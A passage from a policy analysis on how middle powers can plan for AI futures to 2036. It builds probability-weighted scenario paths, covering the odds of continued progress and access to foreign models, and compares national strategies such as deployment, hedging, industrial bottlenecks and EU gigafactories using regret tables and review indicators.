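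The best template for a middle power is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including access to models. The office first used the method in 2023 with five uncertainties. The two extremes of each gave 32 possible combinations. Staff removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

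The 2026 edition spreads five scenarios over three levels of capability, so some have the same technology. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, several American companies build the leading systems, and access scores 3. In the second, two American companies hold almost the whole market, open-weight models trail by about 18 months, and access scores 1.

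| Set | Speed of progress | Who leads | Other countries' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Varies | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Varies | Varies | Depends on US strategy |
| Özcan and colleagues | Varies | Varies | Part of the story, but not a separate variable |
| Pavel and colleagues | Fixed: AGI is possible | Varies | Part of the story, but not a separate variable |
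| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Varies | Varies | Not a separate variable |
| Government Office for Science | Varies | Varies | Varies |

### Why they give no odds

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because the experts they consulted had little confidence in any forecast to 2030, and the evidence ruled out none of the four scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as out of scope, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, and so never consider it seriously. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside temporarily, though they call a stall in progress unlikely.

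Sullivan and Feldman want odds for each possible world, but leave the government to estimate them. They advise officials to use the world that seems most likely to them as a base case and test every major policy against it. Officials should then check the same policies against the most dangerous worlds, and intelligence agencies should update the odds as evidence arrives.

Leaving out probabilities makes sense in a workshop, where participants might dismiss a scenario labeled "5%" without discussing it, but it makes less sense when a ministry sets a budget. If most of the money goes to projects that need cheap foreign models, the ministry is already assuming it will have access to them, and writing down a probability lets others challenge that assumption.

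Scenarios can be given probabilities that add up to 100% only if they don't overlap and together cover every possible future. Most published scenarios don't meet that condition. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios. Any detailed story is also very unlikely, because each added detail lowers its probability, as with Leicht's five claims. Planners should therefore assign probabilities to broad paths and use the stories only as examples of each path.

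### How long rapid progress lasts

The most important division is between futures in which rapid progress lasts and those in which it breaks off. By the test suggested earlier, it breaks off if the length of software task that AI can complete fails to double in two consecutive years. If the chance of a break is h each year, the chance that rapid progress lasts n years is

(1 − h)^n

If rapid progress has a 3% risk of ending each year, the probability that it lasts ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%. At a yearly risk of 8% the probability is 43%, and at 15% it is 20%. All three risks are illustrative. The opening example gave ten years of rapid progress a probability of 60%, which implies a yearly risk of about 5%. A planner may find the yearly risk easier to judge than a probability for the decade. The yearly risk has to include a fall in investment, a war over Taiwan, an agreement to stop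 and the exhaustion of current methods.

The risk will probably vary from year to year. Spending can keep growing fast for a few more years but must then slow, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk is 4% until the end of 2029, 15% for the next three years and 8% for the last four. The chance of ten rapid years is then 0.96³ × 0.85³ × 0.92⁴, or 39%.

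A planner who doesn't know the annual risk that rapid progress will end can also learn about it over time. Suppose 3%, 8% and 15% seem equally likely. The chance that rapid progress lasts five years is then 65%. If it does, the lower risks become more plausible, and the chance of another five years rises to 70%.

These calculations treat a break as final. Progress could instead pause for two years while developers look for a new method, and then resume. The formula therefore somewhat understates the chance that AI in 2036 is about as capable as ten rapid years would have made it.

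#### If most of the change comes early

The chance of ten uninterrupted years may matter much less than it seems. The table compares it with the average share of the decade's change that occurs before a break. One column assumes equal change every year, and the last assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the change comes in the first three years.

| Yearly risk of a break | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years | Average share of change, if spread evenly | Average share, if 70% comes in the first 3 years |
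|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 74% | 85% | 90% |
| 8% | 78% | 43% | 65% | 76% |
| 15% | 61% | 20% | 46% | 61% |

If rapid progress has a 15% chance of ending each year, it is unlikely to last the full decade. But if most of the decade's change would come early, 61% of it still happens on average.

Change would come early if AI soon took over most AI research. In the earlier strong-feedback example, developers make as much progress in 2.3 years as they would have made in ten at the old pace. A break in 2030 would then come too late to spare a country most of the disruption. Change could also come early for one ministry because the AI ability most relevant to its work is close. A cyber-defence agency may face most of its new threats by 2029, whatever happens to AI in the 2030s.

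The effects of AI may reach a health or education ministry late, because organisations take years to adopt what models can already do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that even if AI had stopped improving in 2026, its spread would still transform the world over the following years, much as electricity did.

### A worked set for 2036

The four paths below run from late 2026 to late 2036. Each covers a different range of total progress by the best models, so every possible future falls on exactly one path. Progress is measured in the "old years" used earlier, each equal to a year's progress at the pace before October 2025. The boundaries and probabilities are illustrative. "Good access" means that organisations in the middle power can use a model no more than a year behind the best one in existence.

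| Path | Progress by late 2036 | Chance of the path | Gap between the US and China | Chance of good access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Under 3 old years | 10% | 0 to 3 months | 90% |
| Slower steady growth | 3 to 8 old years | 30% | 0 to 9 months | 80% |
| Continued rapid growth | 8 to 20 old years | 35% | 6 to 18 months | 60% |
| Acceleration through automated research | Over 20 old years | 25% | 6 to 24 months, but far larger in ability | 40% |

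On the plateau path, the best models of 2036 can complete software tasks that take a person weeks or months, but people still have to check the models' judgement. The leading developers' progress stalls, so Chinese and other developers catch up and prices fall. Access is good because many companies sell similar products. The remaining 10% covers bans on open weights, like the one in the Centre for Future Generations' story, and severe chip shortages.

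Slower, steady growth is likely if spending on chips levels off and AI's help with research fades. Flat spending alone would give about five and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. By 2036, AI might match an average person at most cognitive tasks and finish month-long projects, though people would still set its direction. The Government Office for Science describes roughly this level in its two middle scenarios, but for 2030. This path gives Chinese chips time to improve, so the gap could close.

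Continued rapid growth probably requires AI to keep speeding up research, because spending can't grow at its present rate for ten years. In this scenario, models outperform top experts at almost all cognitive work that someone can check, and at much of the rest. Robots are useful outside factories, though less dependable than software. American companies still usually sell to foreigners, but governments intervene more as the models become more dangerous. If the chance of another order like the one against Fable 5 is 10% a year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one by late 2036 is about 65%.

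On the acceleration path, AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, probably before 2031. The physical economy changes more slowly because factories and clinical trials still take time. The gap between the leaders may stay the same in months while growing much larger in ability. In the strong-feedback example, a follower seven months behind the leader starts out behind by a year of progress at the old pace. About two years later, the same seven months equal three years of progress at that pace.

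Access is hardest to predict on this path. A developer might earn more by using its best models for its own research than by selling them, and its government might treat them as weapons. However, the developer might also sell them widely to pay for more chips. If automated research keeps widening the lead, a middle power without access would have little chance of catching up and little to bargain with.

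The paths should agree with forecasts made in other ways. The combined forecast in the previous part gave AI a 38% chance of surpassing top experts by the end of 2030. Suppose that chance is 90% on the acceleration path, 40% with continued rapid growth, 5% with slower growth and zero on a plateau. Weighting these by the chance of each path gives 22.5% + 14% + 1.5%, which is also 38%. If the two figures had differed widely, at least one of the estimates would have needed to change.

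In the table, rapid progress with good access has only a 31% chance, so a plan that relies on both assumes a lot. The two rapid paths, continued rapid growth and acceleration, together have a 60% chance. Multiplying each path's chance by its chance of good access gives 21% and 10%, which add up to the 31%. The other 29% is rapid progress without good access. Across all four paths, the chance of good access is 64%.

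The cause of a slowdown matters as well as its size. If developers run out of productive methods, they will probably need fewer new chips, and a middle power could buy them cheaply. If a blockade of Taiwan stops production, progress might slow just as much while chips become unaffordable. A planner should test important projects against both kinds of slowdown.

### Common errors

Readers often treat the middle scenario as the forecast, especially in a set of three or five. In the British set, the third of five is "Augmented Growth", which has the highest possible scores for security and international cooperation. The Government Office for Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so a department that took it as the central forecast would be planning for the most favourable future of the five. An even number of paths removes the obvious middle, but readers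 may still plan for only one path. Even the most likely path in the worked set has only a 35% chance, so a plan that fits only that path probably won't fit what happens.

Another error is to leave out the extremes because they seem strange or embarrassing. The lowest capability score in the British set still means AI far better than today's, so the set cannot be used to test a policy against a complete stall. All eight of RAND's scenarios assume that AGI is possible. In the worked set, the plateau and acceleration have a combined chance of 35%. Acceleration would do the most damage to slow projects, so leaving it out would make them look safer than they are.

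A set of scenarios that varies the speed of AI progress but not access to AI looks complete, so the omission is easy to overlook. A hospital service that runs on one American model could do well in all four of the OECD's scenarios and still fail in the first week of an order restricting exports.

The last error is to keep using scenarios that events have overtaken. The OECD's stall scenario has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030. METR had already measured a task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, before the OECD published the paper, and the figure is now 27 hours. In the OECD's slowdown scenario, AI reaches two days, or 48 hours, by mid-2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass that level around March 2027. METR has changed its tasks since late 2025, so the comparison is rough, but planners using these scenarios should at least update the starting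 points.

In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, the plateau begins in late 2026, when a shortage of data and investment stops companies from training ever-larger models. Investment has instead more than doubled in a year. A plateau could still begin later for the same reasons, so the scenario mainly needs a new date.

Britain developed its first scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. The new set is already becoming dated, since the 12-hour time horizon it cites from February 2026 is less than half of METR's November figure. At the present pace, a review every six months would make more sense than one every three years.

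A review doesn't require new scenarios each time, because new evidence can change the odds of the existing ones. Suppose that during 2027 a second company shows the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic. As illustrative figures, the chance of seeing this is 5% on the plateau path, 20% with slower growth, 50% with continued rapid growth and 80% with acceleration. Multiplying each path's old probability by its figure and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new odds of 1%, 14%, 40% and 45%. The chance of good access would fall from 64% to 54%, even if no government had changed its policy, because access is least secure on the paths with the fastest progress.

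## Test national plans against the scenarios

No strategy proposed for middle powers needs all five claims in Leicht's forecast to hold, but most need continued access to foreign models, which the forecast leaves out. The table lists what each strategy depends on.

| Strategy | What has to be true | What matters much less |
|---|---|---|
| Own an industrial bottleneck | AI improves fast while some physical inputs stay scarce | Whether companies or states build the models |
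| Bargain hard with Washington | American firms lead, and the US needs its allies to beat China | Whether progress lasts ten years |
| Deploy foreign models widely | Foreign suppliers keep selling good models | How fast the frontier moves |
| Align with one superpower | That power stays near the front and keeps its promises | Whether Chinese companies keep publishing weights |
| Hedge between suppliers | Several suppliers stay near the frontier | The goodwill of any one government |
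| Pool money and purchasing | Industrial AI stays open to newcomers until about 2030 | Access to the very best models |
| Build a frontier model | Progress slows enough to catch up, or foreign access ends | Foreign models, though not foreign chips |

### Trading on a bottleneck

Leicht advises middle powers to stay out of the race to build models and to buy only enough computing power to run essential services at home. They should instead invest in a non-AI sector that is needed to turn better models into results in the physical world. Candidates include Dutch lithography, Japanese and South Korean robotics, and German factories that could quickly make what AI designs. As intelligence gets cheaper, the inputs it has to be combined with become more valuable, and a country that controls one could trade access to it for chips, models and military protection. It should do so early, because Leicht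 expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. If AI advances less than expected, the country would still have a stronger industry.

The main objection is that AI may help the United States and China to do these things for themselves. Leicht answers with comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain from specialising even if one of them is better at everything. That guarantees a country something to sell, but it gives no leverage unless buyers have no other supplier. Some niches are already crowded. Brookings notes that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many robots in operation as Japan. The Dutch company ASML is in a much safer position because it is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, but few countries have a company like it.

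Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches, one of which, specialising, closely resembles Leicht's. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. A country that invests in a niche therefore needs the legal power to block the sale of its companies in that niche.

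Forethought proposes a harder bargain, based on a stronger forecast. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the US could outgrow every other economy. Until then, it argues, the US needs its allies' help to beat China. Allies should give that help, but insist in return on buying models on the same terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces. Hosting data centres and buying shares in AI companies would strengthen their position. They would also need to threaten credibly to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the US refuses. As a back-up, Forethought suggests that allies press for American superintelligence that refuses to help anyone crush them.

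Forethought concedes that the back-up may be unachievable. To make it binding, the US would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify that it had. The threat would cause trouble much sooner. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure, and warns that Washington might restrict chips or cloud services even in response to a mild joint effort. The choice between these approaches depends heavily on timing. If superintelligence is two years away, a government might reasonably risk a quarrel with its main ally to secure access, but if it is 20 years away, the same threat could ruin the alliance without any benefit.

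### Buying from abroad

In a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, carried by Wired-Gov, Broderick McDonald and two colleagues argue that Britain and Canada should put deployment first, because using near-frontier models at scale often matters more than having a slightly better one. They propose that the two governments jointly fund defence systems that are ready for use, buy together under common standards, share testing, run joint war games and exchange specialists. Forethought offers a supporting economic argument that makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small share of the value they create, and that most of the factories and expertise AI has to work with are outside the United States.

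Deployment depends less on the forecast being right than any other strategy does. Slow progress would even help, because organisations would have longer to adapt. The strategy's weak point is its reliance on continued access to models. The commentary appeared in February 2026, four months before the order against Fable 5, and none of its five proposals secures a supply of models. Leicht and Ball, who argued for adaptation in the same month, list durable access among the questions middle powers still have to answer.

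A country can secure supply by aligning with a superpower, another of Chatham House's approaches. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the country accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. A junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change, and the US will hold at least two presidential elections before late 2036.

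A hedging country buys from several suppliers and builds its own systems only where it most needs independence. Japan relies on American chips and cloud services but funds Japanese-language models for government use. Chatham House recommends procurement rules that prevent lock-in, along with reserve funds and substitutes negotiated in advance. Hedging costs more, takes skilled staff and may annoy every supplier. Washington drafted a letter, which it may never have sent, telling governments that joining Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.

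Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, but American policy could limit access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it imposed them on allies too, a country's main supply and its fallback could both depend on the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of lawfully obtained weights, and the hardware to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

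### Building together

Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the equipment. Governments would commit a fixed share of their purchasing in these areas, and companies could borrow against the orders. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, so committing 1% would create €20 billion of annual demand without a new tax or joint debt.

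The difficulty is getting governments to keep buying from one another's suppliers for years. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet, a product and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards and pilot schemes but no rival to the American companies. It also estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars and that the most likely public sources could provide tens of billions.

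Chatham House describes growing interest in a joint "Airbus" project for AI models. The best argument for one is that no foreign government could switch off the finished model. But unlike an airliner, which sells for decades, a model falls behind within months. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, Guy Ward-Jackson calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments for this reason. The project would also replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. Leicht estimates that a joint project would cost $500 billion, which makes it by far the most expensive strategy here.

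A cheaper option is to build or adapt models that lag behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars. Either can give a country a useful minimum level of capability, but an attacker may have a newer model.

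### What governments have done and what they assumed

#### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has made the largest joint commitment. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) supported a network of "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the plan's forecast that the next generation of models would bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, concluded that the Commission saw the EU as a potential leader in the race to build AGI. The plan thus assumed both fast progress and a European role in producing it. Progress has been fast, but there is little sign that Europe is leading.

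The tender opened in July 2026, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion expected from companies. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000 today.

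Most of the public money is not yet certain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, each medium site can receive €100 million from the EU in its first phase and €400 million in its second, and each large site can receive twice as much. If all seven sites go ahead, the EU would contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. The €1 billion is firm, but the €4 billion depends on an EU budget from 2028 that member states have not agreed. Member states are also expected to match the EU's share.

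The deadline for bids, originally 12 November, has slipped too. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved it to February 2027 for medium sites, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for large sites now have until 30 December. Sites should open within 18 months of contract signing, so late 2028 is a realistic opening date for the first ones.

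A more basic problem is that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to industry experts quoted in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, who spoke to the news site Reporter. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but the experts put current demand at 30% for training and 70% for running. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several consortia preparing bids, so "standstill" is too strong, though Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics. The EU could reduce the risk by dropping the training quota. Chips that run models for hospitals and factories would be useful on all four paths, but chips reserved for training would be useful only if European developers needed them.

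#### The von der Leyen statement

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its seven-year budget from the start and had kept less than 4% for the unexpected.

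That November more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, which they said promoted the marketing claims of technology companies. More than 200 scientists and scholars eventually signed the request. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes one of the scientists, Kris Shrishak, warning of harmful policies and wasted public funds. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

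The scientists were right that she gave no evidence and no test of what "approach" meant, but her claim looks better now than it did then. By the end of 2026 AI had helped to solve famous open problems in mathematics, although OpenAI's agents still often failed at research tasks of a few hours. Her conclusion also didn't depend on when expert-level AI would arrive. A government that cannot tell whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2050 has even more reason to keep some of its budget uncommitted than one that knows.

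#### Britain, Canada and Asia

Britain's armed forces are acting on the deployment forecast. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that their head, Richard Knighton, set up a task force in June 2026 that can bypass normal procurement and recruitment to get AI into use sooner. Knighton expects the side that adopts technology faster to win. His approach assumes that Britain will have access to good models, but the RUSI commentary leaves open whether it will.

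Canada has a £1.1 billion strategy to expand domestic computing. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, so Canada's money would buy less than half of one. A cluster that size is sensible for running models but far too small for training frontier ones.

Japan is betting that industrial AI will still be open to newcomers at the end of the decade. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans to release a general model around the 2028 financial year and one for robots around 2030. If rapid growth continues, those dates are late but workable. If automated research takes off, both models could arrive when foreign models already have the same skills. Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

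South Korea pays domestic consortia to compete at building models. It produced eight notable models in 2025, far fewer than the United States or China. India supports models such as Sarvam, which work in Indian languages and serve health and education. Both governments assume that a model behind the frontier is still worth having. This is very likely true for India's purposes, because global developers may neglect smaller languages and a teacher doesn't need a model that can prove theorems.

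#### Laws and guidance

Schwab and colleagues examined the policies on general-purpose AI that twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer had adopted by July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no provision required developers to have their models evaluated.

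The prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so enforcement usually has to wait for someone to cause harm. This approach could work if AI improved slowly enough for regulators to learn from each incident. With faster progress, a regulator might still be investigating one model when a much more capable one replaced it. Almost all the bodies that test models also lack the power to act on what they find.

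### A worked example with regrets

A planner can compare strategies by how much a government would regret each one. A strategy's regret on a given path is the best score any strategy achieves on that path minus its own score. The strategy whose worst regret is smallest is least likely to leave the government far behind what it could have had.

An industrial economy that can afford one main strategy could standardise on the best American models, invest in a bottleneck, spread its services across several suppliers and open-weight models, or join a project to build a frontier model. The table below gives illustrative scores, from 0 to 100, for benefits after costs by late 2036, with regrets in brackets. It assumes good access to foreign models, as defined in the scenarios.

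| Strategy | Plateau | Slower growth | Rapid growth | Acceleration | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy foreign models | 50 (0) | 70 (0) | 85 (0) | 75 (15) | 15 |
| Own a bottleneck | 30 (20) | 50 (20) | 75 (10) | 90 (0) | 20 |
| Hedge | 45 (5) | 60 (10) | 70 (15) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Joint frontier model | 25 (25) | 30 (40) | 20 (65) | 5 (85) | 85 |

Deployment scores highest on three paths and has the smallest maximum regret. It scores somewhat lower under acceleration because organisations cannot adapt as fast as the models improve. A bottleneck becomes more valuable the faster AI advances. The joint model scores badly on every path. It competes with many cheap, similar products on a plateau, and under acceleration it is obsolete before it is finished.

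### If foreign access ends

Now suppose that the country loses good access early in the decade and has only models more than a year behind the best.

| Strategy | Plateau | Slower growth | Rapid growth | Acceleration | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy foreign models | 35 (10) | 40 (15) | 25 (25) | 5 (30) | 30 |
| Own a bottleneck | 25 (20) | 35 (20) | 35 (15) | 35 (0) | 20 |
| Hedge | 45 (0) | 55 (0) | 50 (0) | 25 (10) | 10 |
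| Joint frontier model | 30 (15) | 45 (10) | 45 (5) | 10 (25) | 25 |

Hedging is now the best choice. Deployment has the largest worst-case regret, because the country has built its services around models it can no longer use. The joint model looks much better than before, but still does worse than hedging on every path.

A government that doesn't know whether it will keep access has to consider both tables. Across all eight cases, the largest regret is 20 for the bottleneck, 30 for deployment and for hedging, and 85 for the joint model. Weighted by the earlier odds for each path and for good access, the average scores of the first three are close, at 54 for deployment and for hedging and 52 for the bottleneck. The joint model averages 25.

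The bottleneck plan's advantage depends on the bottleneck surviving. If AI lets the great powers replace it, the plan's scores under acceleration might fall to 40 with access and 10 without. Its worst regret would then rise to 35, while hedging's would fall to 15. Before choosing Leicht's roadmap, a government should ask engineers how long rivals with much better AI would need to copy its chosen industry.

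In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects a middle power's best strategy to depend on the great powers' aims. If Washington and Beijing share their best models only with trusted partners, a middle power would have to be indispensable to one of them and able to guard its secrets. If the two compete for sales instead, a country mainly needs export earnings to pay for AI. The hardest case is one where the US restricts its models and China sells cheap ones freely. A country that chose the Chinese models could regret it if the US models became essential for defence.

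Waiting is also risky. Leicht warns that governments that secure neither chips nor model access in time may end up accepting Chinese-built infrastructure on China's terms.

### Steps that pay on every path

Governments can combine strategies. Suppose the deploying country also keeps an open-weight fallback for its essential services. Assume this lowers its score by three points on every path when access is good, and brings it within five points of the hedging strategy when access isn't good. The worst regret across all eight cases then falls from 30 to 18, and the average score rises to 57, the best of any option here. The combination also has the smallest worst regret if the bottleneck loses its value.

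Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such a fallback would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and there is a 10% yearly chance of an 18-day interruption like the one in June. That is an average of 1.8 lost days a year, so the fallback pays for itself if it prevents about $56 million of damage per lost day, or about 1% of daily output in a $2 trillion economy. A country that follows the deployment strategy could easily lose that much, though one that barely uses AI would not.

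Other steps also make sense whichever path comes true:

- Staff who can test and adapt models, for tens of millions of dollars a year. Without them a government has to take suppliers' claims on trust.
- Contracts that set out access, notice periods and the right to move data to another supplier. They cannot override a government order, but they can prevent commercial disputes from having the same effect.
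- Regular drills in which a hospital or tax office switches to its fallback for a day.
- Basic computer security. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-run attacks so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.
- Faster electricity connections, which factories can use if data centres do not come.

Some commitments are worthwhile only in particular futures. A joint frontier model is useful mainly if its members lose access to foreign models and progress is slow enough for them to catch up. Large training clusters are useful if domestic developers succeed. Exclusive alignment depends on one government keeping its promises, and the threat to supply China that Forethought describes makes sense only if superintelligence is close. A government may still want to make one of these commitments, but it should state the odds it is relying on and spend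 the money in stages.

### Indicators that should reopen the plan

A plan made in late 2026 needs dates or events that trigger a review. The thresholds below are judgements, set far enough from the latest figures that ordinary noise should rarely cross them.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Reopen the plan if | Where and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the 50% time horizon | 3.6 months | It is above 7 months or below 2.5 months, measured over a year | METR, usually after major model releases |
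| Gap between the best open-weight and closed models | 8 points on the Epoch index, or about 7 months | It exceeds 14 points, or about a year at the present pace | Epoch AI, as it scores new models |
| Capital expenditure of the five largest US spenders | $230 billion a quarter, up 118% in a year | Yearly growth is below 20% for two quarters in a row | Company results, every quarter |
| Access rules | June order against Fable 5 lifted; new chip rule since November | Washington restricts foreign use of another model, or a leading Chinese developer stops publishing weights | US Federal Register, every working day; company statements |
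| Progress due to AI research help | About 1.7 times the normal pace at Anthropic | It passes 2.5 times at one company or 1.5 times at a second | METR and company reports, with no fixed schedule |

A longer doubling time and weaker capital expenditure would each make the slower paths more likely. The government could then delay chip purchases and give more weight to projects that finish in the 2030s. Stronger research acceleration would give the government reason to sign access contracts at once and to stop or redesign any project due to open after 2028. If open-weight models fall more than a year behind the frontier, falling back on them no longer counts as good access, and services that face human opponents, such as cyber defence, need another arrangement.

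The most important indicator has the least regular source, METR's measurement at Anthropic. That measurement relied on special access, and nobody has promised to repeat it at other companies. The Federal Register can also omit orders to a single company, such as the private letter that cut off Fable 5. A ministry should therefore assign someone to ask the developers directly every quarter.

If each of the five indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%, but the chance of two or more is only 8%. One crossed threshold should therefore lead to a review within weeks, and two should lead to a change in major spending. New limits on foreign use are an exception. The government should switch its essential services to the fallback as soon as an order affects them, because the June order gave Anthropic only 90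 minutes to comply.
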